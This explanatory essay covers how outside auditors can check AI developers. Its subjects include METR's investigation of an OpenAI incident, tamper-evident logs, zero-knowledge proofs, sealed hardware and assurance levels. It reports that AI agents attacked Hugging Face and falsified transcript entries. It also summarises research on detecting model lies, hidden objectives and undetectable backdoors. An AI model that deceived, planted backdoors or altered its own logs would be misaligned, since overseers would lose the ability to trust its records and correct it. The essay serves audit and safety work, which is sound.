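Most of the reasons to doubt that the investigation was independent come from METR's own disclosures. OpenAI set the dates, collected the records and supplied the model that read them. It could delete passages from the report, and it suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone. METR says it knew that its conduct might discourage other developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

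Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, reports that the scope of METR's work caused friction inside OpenAI too. Mia Glaese, a vice-president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI assigned to work with METR, said he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

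The investigation did produce findings that a company would have little reason to publish on its own. The investigators established that the first transcripts covered a minority of the activity, pressed for more, and published the scale of the attack. They also disclosed the redactions. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this, but a false statement would damage METR's reputation.

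Readers have an outside analysis of how the agents behaved, based on evidence that OpenAI supplied. METR was not allowed to assess how OpenAI itself behaved, so readers must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of that.

### Asking the bank directly

In a procedure called external confirmation, a financial auditor checks information about a client by writing to a third party, such as the client's bank. Under ISA 505, the international standard on the subject, the auditor must control the process by choosing whom to ask, sending the request and receiving the reply directly. A bank letter that arrives through the client therefore doesn't count as external confirmation.

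The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can happen without such a check. Wirecard's accounts included large sums that trustees supposedly held for it in Asian banks. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that for several years EY, the company's auditor, had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard said it held there, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself.

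In June 2020, EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets. The money was supposed to be in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents supporting its claim were false, and the country's central bank said the money had never entered its financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. EY called the affair an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and said that even a robust audit may fail to uncover such a fraud.

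EY is right in its defence that a third party can collude with the client. A trustee the client picked is also a weaker source than the bank that is supposed to hold the money. The auditor should go to whoever holds the original record, using contact details from an independent directory.

AI auditors can request some records directly from outside parties. The lender's auditor can ask the credit bureau and the bank for theirs. If a developer says it trained a model in a certain month, the cloud provider that rented it the computers can confirm how much computing it used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also went through the outside storage service and a customer's account at Modal, a cloud computing company, so both firms may hold logs of parts of the attack. Outside parties will usually need the audited company's permission to answer, so the auditor should ask for it in writing at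 the start, when a refusal would itself be informative.

### Logs that the company can't rewrite

Outside parties have only some of the evidence, so an auditor still needs the company's own logs. Their value depends largely on protections set up before anyone thinks of changing them. The simplest is to copy each entry, as the software writes it, to storage run by another organisation, where entries can be added but not edited or deleted. If OpenAI had sent each message on the board to such storage, the administrator rights the agents had on 19 July would not have let them change or delete the copies.

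A company may not want to give outsiders its logs. It can instead link the entries with hashes, the codes described earlier that fix a file's content. Each entry's code covers both the entry and the previous code:

code₁ = hash(entry₁)

codeₙ = hash(entryₙ + codeₙ₋₁)

If the lender later changes entry 500, code 500 and every code after it will change. The lender could recalculate them all, so it also has to send the latest code to the auditor at regular intervals. If it sends one every midnight, it can't change anything recorded before the most recent midnight without creating a mismatch with a code the auditor already has. Major web browsers rely on public logs built on a related principle to check the certificates that identify websites.

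The auditor should also look for gaps. Suppose the lender numbers its 10,000 applications as they arrive and prints the number on each applicant's letter. If it deletes the records of 100 declined women, 100 numbers are missing. If it renumbers the file to close the gaps, every application after the first deletion has a number that doesn't match its letter. If the deletions are scattered at random, the first will usually be among the first few hundred applications, so almost any one letter will expose the change, whereas the auditor needed about 300 donors without numbering.

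The lender could fill the gaps with invented applications, but the credit bureau would have no record of them. If the lender marked the missing numbers as cancelled, the auditor would ask to see those applications and contact the people named in them.

Timestamps need the same protection. The transcripts that METR received gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover the time of each action within the limits of the investigation. The investigators estimated the times from clues in the transcripts and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Software that saves the exact time with each log entry would have made these estimates unnecessary.

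None of these measures helps if an entry was false when the software wrote it, or if the software never recorded the event. Even a perfectly protected log would have contained some of the falsified transcript entries. To catch those, the auditor needs a second record of the same event, made by something the agent can't control, such as the network equipment that carried its requests.

### What staff can tell an auditor

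Staff can tell an auditor which logs exist and describe events that no log recorded. METR asked to speak with researchers investigating the incident, who explained how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. People working on the company's own inquiry are a good source on how data was assembled, but a weaker one on whether the company ignored warnings, since some of them may share responsibility.

To test a company's account, an auditor should pick names from the staff list and interview people separately, if possible without a manager or company lawyer present. Questions about facts work better than questions about attitudes. If three of the lender's employees give different answers to "Who can change the approval cut-off, and when did someone last change it?", the auditor can check the settings log to see which of them is right. Matching answers are less informative, because staff may have rehearsed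 them or all read the same policy.

Employees' willingness to speak matters more than the number of interviews. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden cut-off and each has a 10 per cent chance of telling the auditor, independently of the others. Interviewing five of them gives the auditor a 41 per cent chance of hearing about it, and interviewing all 20 gives an 88 per cent chance. If fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 2 per cent, interviewing all 20 gives only a 33 per cent chance.

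### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to write to the outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt, who had worked on the METR investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three say they never shared confidential information outside the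 company.

The dismissed researchers describe being given different reasons. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think.

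Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes Wang as saying the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had access for recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it, and had opened the message by mistake and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI denies retaliating. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries in full, the company says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. It says the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it remains committed to working with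 outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was no more specific about its reasons. Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks and keeping personnel matters private. But neither outsiders nor OpenAI's staff can judge between the two accounts without the evidence. As Understanding AI observes, a company that had fired people in retaliation would have strong reasons not to admit it, so employees can learn little from a denial.

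For an auditor, the damage may be similar whichever account is true. Staff have seen a colleague dismissed after working closely with outside investigators, and they don't know which of his actions led to the dismissal. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

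### Protected channels

Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Before an audit begins, the company and the auditor could agree in writing on which subjects staff may and may not discuss and which messaging system to use. The rules would give employees who follow them a defence and give the company a standard for judging suspected leaks. If the company had approved a messaging app that staff trusted, it would be harder to dismiss someone for using an unapproved one.

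The auditor should control the channel employees use to contact it. Employees would write from their own devices to an address that the company doesn't run, and the auditor would keep their names out of the report. When only a few people know a fact, reporting it could still identify the source, so the auditor can use the tip to decide which records to request and then cite the records. For example, if an employee of the lender reveals a second settings file, the auditor can ask for every settings file on the server as part of a routine request.

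Anonymous reports can be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor should treat them as reasons to investigate, like the flags discussed earlier. The contract could also require the company to tell the auditor if it dismisses or disciplines anyone who took part in the audit, and to give its reasons and evidence in confidence. The auditor could then compare the company's account with that person's, which the public can't do for the OpenAI dismissals.

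## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A company may refuse to show an auditor its model's weights or its customers' records because a leak could help competitors or break privacy law. Two technologies can give the auditor evidence about such material without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a statement about its model mathematically. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a test and signs a record of the code it ran.

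### Proving a result about the lender's classifier

Suppose the lender refuses to hand over its classifier. The classifier multiplies each of an applicant's details by a weight, adds the results into a score and compares the score with a cut-off. The lender and the auditor first agree on the exact calculation, including the fairness measure and the 0.10 tolerance. The lender then commits to its weights and cut-off by sending the auditor a hash of them, mixed with a random string. The auditor sends the 400 test applications only after receiving the hash.

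The lender runs the classifier on its own computers and produces a proof that it knows weights, a cut-off and a random string that match the hash, and that using them in the agreed calculation on these 400 applications gives a gap of at most 0.10. The auditor's software checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, the auditor learns that this is true, but not the weights, the individual decisions or the exact gap.

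The lender's real gap on these applications is 0.11, so the statement is false. In an ordinary audit the lender could pass by changing two answers, but here every decision has to follow from the committed weights. A dishonest company has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, a property cryptographers call soundness. The lender can still decline to supply a proof, so the auditor has to treat a missing proof as a failed test.

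The auditor can trust a calculation they never saw because a false result makes an equation fail, and a random test will almost certainly detect the failure. Suppose the committed weights give two applicants scores of 3 and 5, but the lender claims 3 and 6. The proof system turns the lists into the expressions 3 + 5z and 3 + 6z, which are equal only when z is 0. The expressions for two different lists of 400 scores can be equal for at most 399 values of z. If the software picks z at random from 10²⁴ numbers after the lender has committed to its scores, a false list has less than one chance in 10²¹ of passing. Special commitments let the lender prove the value of each expression at z without revealing the lists. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses this principle to check multiplications inside neural networks.

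These proof systems work on whole numbers, so the lender has to round its model's weights first. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding made image classifiers 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate on three datasets. Like compression, rounding can reverse decisions close to the cut-off. The proof covers only the rounded version, so the lender should use that version for its customers too.

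### Fair training and audits on request

Confidential-PROFITT (Shamsabadi et al., 2023) lets a company prove that a decision tree is a valid and fair result for the company's private training data, without proving every training step. Decision trees sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. A survey, *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), reports that the proof takes less than two minutes. It covers fairness on the training data, which the company chooses.

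Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, ZkAudit, is more general. The company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask any question that a program can answer from the data and weights, and the company returns the answer with a proof.

The training proof is the expensive part. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The researchers estimated the price of several audits from cloud computing rates:

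| Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| How highly does a film recommender rank a given film, to within five percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same, to within one point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | $108 |
| How would a film recommender behave if the company had trained it differently? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs the most, $8,456, because the company has to prove the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that an S&P 500 company pays on average for a financial audit. But a financial audit pays people to examine a whole company, and the $8,456 covers computing time for one question about a small model.

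### Fairness certificates for real customers

A test before launch doesn't cover the decisions that customers later receive. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) extends the proof to those decisions. The lender commits to its model and proves that the model is fair on a dataset the lender picks. When a customer applies, her software and the lender exchange signed copies of the application and the decision, and her software sends the auditor a hash of both.

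At the audit, the lender commits to all its records and proves that the gap across them is within the tolerance. The auditor then draws a random sample of ν records from each group. For each sampled record, the lender proves that the committed model produced the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash. If cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, then:

P(detection) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

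The formula uses half of ε because the lender could split its false records between the two groups. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a one-percentage-point change, the auditor needs about 600 records from each group, whether the lender has 10,000 customers or ten million. Every customer's hash works like a verification query, so the lender can't learn which answers are safe to alter.

Franzese and colleagues timed the system on a laptop with logistic regression, a simple model much like the lender's. The initial proof took from 10 seconds for about 2,000 people to 157 seconds for about 45,000. Each customer's exchange took about a quarter of a second. The audit took about 83 minutes with 7,600 sampled records, enough that a one-point change would have about a five-in-a-billion chance of going undetected. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, they estimate an average of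 under ten seconds per customer, based on the speed of another proof system. An earlier method, FairProof, took about four minutes per customer for a network with only 130 parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reports a later system that proves fairness 96 to 161 times faster than OATH in some comparisons.

OATH assumes that customers are real, give true details and don't collude with the lender. If the lender could add 100 fictitious women to the 5,000 in its file and approve them all, the women's approval rate would rise from 49 to 50 per cent, and the lender would pass. The auditor therefore needs someone other than the lender to confirm customers' identities.

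### Proofs for large language models

Training repeats millions of small adjustments, so proving how a company trained a model is substantially harder than proving what the finished model did (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an older image classifier. Its own method leaves training out of the proof. The company commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the company proves how well the model predicts them. The test could also compare how well the model predicts two groups of texts, or look for signs that it memorised a particular document.

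Published times for language models are not directly comparable, because researchers measured different things on different computers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the time for a complete run of Meta's Llama 2 with an existing system, zkLLM, while Wang and Liang's team timed only parts of the calculation.

| Parameters | Source | What the researchers timed | Time to produce the proof |
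|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.5 billion | Liang and colleagues | Main operations, added together | 41 to 59 seconds |
| 7 billion | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | A complete run | 388 seconds |
| 13 billion | Liang and colleagues | Main operations, added together | 131 seconds |
| 671 billion | Wang | One matrix multiplication on 24 tokens | 57 hours |

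Generating proofs for 400 test questions, at 388 seconds each, would take about 43 hours on the same equipment. A company could manage that for a yearly audit but not for every customer. The auditor would need about 16 minutes to check the proofs.

Wang adapted DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and concludes that verifiable AI is "already within reach". The measurements don't yet support this for a model of that size, because the multiplication in the table is one of 11 in a single attention layer, and DeepSeek-V3 has dozens of layers. However, about 95 per cent of the 57 hours went on proofs about the weights, which the company could reuse in later runs. Wang also used an ordinary processor and expects graphics chips (GPUs) to be far faster. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still concludes that proofs for models with tens of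 billions of parameters require too much computation to be practical.

Evidence takes less computation to produce if the auditor accepts less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network, which the auditor can check in about 12 milliseconds. Because this checks only a sample of the calculation, an auditor would have to repeat it to detect a small change reliably.

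### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer. Its memory stays encrypted, and its design prevents the computer's owner from reading that memory or interfering with the programs inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider can check what is running there, a process called remote attestation. When the environment starts, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and of the software it loads, called measurements, and signs them with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measurements with those of software that both sides have inspected.

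In the lender's audit, the sealed software would create an encryption key, and the attestation would confirm that the key belonged to that software. The lender would encrypt its weights with the key and the auditor would encrypt the 400 applications with it, so neither could read the other's material. The software would run the test, release a single result and sign a record linking that result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

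The auditor's questions therefore stay secret even after the test. In the zero-knowledge example, the lender received the 400 applications too late to change its model, but could prepare for them if the auditor used them again. Sealed hardware can run the lender's model on applications that the lender can't see, which Godinot and colleagues considered impractical with encryption alone.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, sealed environments that cloud customers can rent, and ran three standard tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the sealed environment, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and $0.12 on a GPU. Sealing therefore made the processor about 2.2 times as expensive to use. The researchers reported that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure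 matches the unsealed processor, and by their own prices the sealed one cost about 48 times as much. They expect sealed GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but reported that the technology couldn't yet combine several GPUs, which the largest models need.

The prototype had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits. The compressed copy answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, and the version on the GPU answered 58.9 per cent. Their system can compress the model inside the sealed environment and sign a record that the copy was made from the original. That record doesn't show that the two behave alike, so the auditor still has to measure the difference if customers use the full model.

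### Trusting the chip maker

An auditor who relies on sealed hardware has to trust the company that made it. Someone who steals a signing key or finds a way into the sealed memory could produce false attestations that look genuine. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks that use side effects of the computation or interfere with memory. The measurements identify the firmware and software, so auditors can reject versions with known weaknesses, but not those with unreported ones.

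Physical security matters especially in an audit, because the company being audited may own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it. An auditor can reduce this risk by running the test in a building that neither side controls. They can also repeat it on chips from different makers, so that anyone faking the result would have to defeat all of them, but one faulty chip would then be enough to leak the weights. Amazon makes secure hardware and also sells its own AI models, so an audit of Amazon would need another maker's hardware.

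### Choosing between them

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The cryptography and the program that builds and checks proofs | The chip maker, the sealed software and the machine's physical security |
| Cost | 388 seconds of proving for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | About 2.2 times the price of an ordinary processor in the 2025 prototype |
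| Scale | Complete runs at 7 billion parameters; parts of larger models | 8 billion parameters in the prototype; more with sealed GPUs |
| What the company must do | Round its model to whole numbers and compute the proofs | Load its model into the sealed environment |
| Who sees the questions | The company, after it commits | Nobody except the auditor |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that need evidence others can recheck without trusting any hardware. It recommends secure hardware where both sides trust the chip maker, and sampling for services that process a constant stream of requests. By that standard, a proof suits the lender's small classifier, which takes little computation. For a large language model, secure hardware is currently more practical.

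Both methods need the company's active cooperation, so neither helps a journalist or a regulator without legal powers. Someone also has to check the program that defines the test. If a programmer sets the tolerance to 0.15 instead of 0.10, the lender can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim, and sealed hardware will also sign the wrong result.

### Correct calculations on false inputs

Neither method can verify that the committed data describe real people. If the lender committed to the file from which it had deleted the records of 100 declined women, it could produce a correct proof of a 0.10 gap. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against manipulated training data. The auditor still has to compare the file with outside sources, such as the credit bureau's count of requests, either before the lender commits to it or as part of the proof.

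A correct proof can also rest on a badly chosen test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company that knows the test data before it commits to a model can prepare one that is over 99 per cent accurate on those data and less than 30 per cent accurate on new cases. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes, including Confidential-PROFITT, at least partly vulnerable to this, in several cases because their designers planned to use public datasets. OATH was one of the three that resisted, because it checks fairness on the decisions that customers receive. Luck and colleagues recommend that auditors use test data that the company has not seen and that are independent of the model and its training data.

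Secrecy also limits what the auditor can discover. Someone reading the lender's settings might notice a higher cut-off for one postcode, as in the earlier example, but a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the agreed statement is true. Auditors can use proofs for claims they already know how to define, but should still ask for some direct access to look for problems nobody anticipated.

The company may also use more than one model. Luck and colleagues describe how an insurer could publish the commitment to its audited model and then prove, for each claim, that this model made the decision. Sealed hardware can similarly give each user a signed receipt that links the reply to the audited model. But these checks cover only customers who get a proof or receipt and whose software verifies it. If the lender handles telephone applications with another model, or lets loan officers overrule the classifier,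 the proofs don't include those decisions. An auditor using OATH could look for them by comparing the number of hashes that customers sent with the credit bureau's count.

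## How much access an auditor needs to catch a false answer

Without the company's help, an auditor can't use proofs or sealed hardware and is limited to what the company has published and what any customer can test.

### Checking claims from public documents

Chaudhury's 2026 study *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 makers of AI models. It assessed whether an outsider could verify each claim using only the information released alongside it, and scored it on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21 per cent, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the setting in which the company ran it.

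If a lender publishes "our model treats men and women equally", the claim is ambiguous because it names no measure of equal treatment. If the lender adds that approval rates for men and women differ by at most ten percentage points, readers still need to know which applicants it counted and which cut-off it used. Even with those details, outsiders couldn't repeat the test without the applications, which the lender can't publish.

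In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a three-point scale, drawing them from 68 model cards (short documents describing a model) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule found 38.1 per cent of the claims well supported and 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated. A claim that can't be verified from public information may still be true, but checking it requires private access.

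### A decision about a different applicant

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each additional step of private access helps an auditor detect a false answer. They trained 1,500 small classifiers that each take five numbers and return one of two decisions, and excluded the least accurate. They then simulated a company that answers the auditor's query with the model's real response to a different input.

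In the lender's case, the auditor would submit Anna's application and receive the decision on Beth's. The simulated company picks Beth from a pool of 2,000 so that the model's decision on her is the opposite of its decision on Anna, her score is about as far from the cut-off as Anna's, and her details are as similar to Anna's as possible.

The researchers trained a detector, itself a small neural network, on about 1,050 of the classifiers, telling it which answers were substitutes. They tested it on about 240 others, where half of the answers were honest. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

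The table shows the average gain from each step, and the totals add up these gains. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between the input and the score.

| What the auditor receives | Average gain | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | | 0.50 |
| Also the raw score | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer | Almost none | 0.64 |
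| Also the first hidden layer | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The detector did no better than guessing when it had only the model's decision, regardless of the detector's size or how many queries the auditor made. "Approve" is a plausible answer for Anna whether or not the model gave it. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of whose application the model processed.

The averages include detectors trained on a single query per classifier. Results improved with more queries, up to about 100 per classifier, so a well-resourced auditor with full access would do better than 0.69.

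Even so, an AUROC of 0.69 is too low to establish that any single answer is false. Suppose that the detector's ratings of honest and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor sets the threshold to flag 5 per cent of honest answers. The detector will then flag about 17 per cent of false ones. If the lender has altered two of its 400 answers, the auditor will get about 20 false alarms and probably miss both alterations. If the lender has substituted 80 answers, the auditor will get about 30 flags, compared with about 20 for an honest lender, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

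Detection also depends on how careful the company is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the company used the most similar applicant with the opposite decision and ignored the scores. Those substitutes tended to fall very close to the cut-off, and an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

### What the experiment leaves out

The simulated company substituted a different applicant but gave the auditor the genuine scores and layers for that applicant. A real company could also invent the layers. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many consistent layers is harder than flipping a decision, but that an auditor would need a capable detector and many answers to notice the fakes.

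The company could instead run Anna's own application through a fairer model. Every layer would then match her details, so a detector that looks for mismatches between the input and the layers would probably find nothing. To catch this, the auditor would need the tests for model substitution described earlier.

The access in the experiment also doesn't include the weights. An auditor who has the weights of a simple classifier doesn't need a detector, because they can run Anna's application and compare the results. They still need to check that customers' decisions come from the same weights.

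An auditor also could not simply copy the method, because the researchers trained the detector on about a thousand classifiers whose true answers they knew. To audit one lender, the auditor would first have to train a similar collection of imitation models and hope that the lender's model resembled them.

### When more questions help more

Auditors who only want to measure fairness need different resources. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers of the same size with a wide range of parity gaps. A neural network estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 answers. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the estimating network had at least 10,000 parameters. Using a larger estimating network reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Access to the scores and hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, because the auditor already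 has the model's decisions, and a parity gap is the difference between two averages of those decisions.

These estimates assumed that every answer was genuine. If a company offers more queries instead of internal access, the extra queries help an auditor measure the gap, but they help detect swapped answers only if some of them are verification queries.

The researchers call such trade-offs an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power, and suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three. The rates come from classifiers with five inputs and 56 hidden values, trained on invented data. The contrast between the two tasks may well hold for large models, because at any size a single decision reveals little about the input and a gap is a difference between averages.

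These particular gains probably won't carry over to language models. Swapped answers may be easier to notice in a chatbot, because a reply to a different question would often be off topic. But a language model's layers contain far more values, and it can give two different honest replies to the same question.

### Detecting lies in language models

Goyal and colleagues studied the separate problem of a model that lies, using four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They used Liars' Bench, a public collection of model replies labeled as honest or lies. In the replies used for training, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The detector received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

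| Access | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, an auditor with 100 conversations and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. Almost all of the benefit of hidden-layer access came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company worried about its secrets might therefore agree to share one layer even if it would refuse to share them all.

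The average hides differences between models. With the reply text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, where its score kept rising with deeper access. If regulators set minimum access based on Gemma, auditors of Mistral's model would be less able to catch false answers.

The detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and all the data, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the others. One unfamiliar kind involved a model giving a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On these lies, the detectors for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and more access made them slightly worse. More training conversations also tended to reduce performance on unfamiliar lies. The researchers suggest that extra detail lets a detector adapt too closely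 to its training examples. An auditor would probably gain more from varied examples of lying than from access to another layer.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In these experiments, the auditor knew what kind of falsehood to look for. An auditor may also need to find out whether a model pursues an undisclosed goal. Goyal and colleagues cite an "auditing game" by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

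The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. With so few teams, skill or luck could also explain part of the difference. The same paper cites Parrack and colleagues (2026), who found that deception detectors with access to a model's internals only weakly outperformed those without it. So deeper access may help more when auditors have to search for a problem than when they already know what to look for.

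### Planted behaviour that inspection can't find

Even an auditor with the weights and training data can miss a backdoor that the developer planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm returns a classifier that works well, but anyone with the firm's secret key can calculate a tiny change to any application, such as a slightly different loan amount, that makes the classifier approve it. The firm could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

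They prove two results, which differ in what the auditor can examine and in which models they cover.

| The auditor has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights, training data and the random numbers used in training | Two simple kinds of model built on random features | Certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve |

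Under the first result, an auditor without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original classifier and the backdoored one disagree. Under the second, no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from one that the firm trained honestly. "Efficient" means the computing time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. Cryptographers generally believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

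Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume it may have a backdoor. But their proof that a backdoor can be hidden from an auditor who has the weights covers only two simple kinds of model. They leave open whether this is possible with other popular training methods, so the theorem doesn't establish that a company could hide a backdoor in a modern language model from an auditor who has its weights.

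A lender also can't use the theorem to hide unfairness towards ordinary applicants. The backdoored classifier has to treat ordinary inputs as a clean one would, so its approval rates for men and women are almost the same as the clean model's, and the auditor can still measure the gap between the two groups. The backdoor affects only inputs that someone has altered with the key.

Because inspection fails, the proposed remedies don't rely on it. In the second result, the firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An auditor could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together, and the firm would then prove that it had trained the model correctly. Such a proof takes a lot of computation and works only if both sides agreed on the training method beforehand.

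Adding random noise to each application before the classifier processes it can also cancel the tiny change. But the auditor needs to know how large such changes can be, and too much noise would make the classifier useless. Training the model a little further may not help, since backdoors of the first kind can survive it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Since no amount of access rules out every deception, an audit report should state what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Each level adds to the access of the one below it. The researchers describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

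| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, its raw scores and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
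| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; constant monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or found a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

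An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the lender's 400 answers as genuine. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the lender's tests and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model matched the one in use. That could expose an outdated test interface, but a lender that prepared for the comparison might still pass. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is designed for a company that cheats at every opportunity.

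The levels set both how deep an auditor's access goes and how many systems it covers. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system thoroughly and misses a riskier one. An AAL-1 audit usually covers one system. An AAL-3 audit covers every system by default, including those used only inside the company.

A finding can be strong even when the company's overall assurance level is low. An auditor can compare the lender's answers with customers' letters without seeing the model's weights, and a mismatch would be strong evidence even in an AAL-1 audit. A report would be more useful if it gave the evidence for each claim as well as an overall level.

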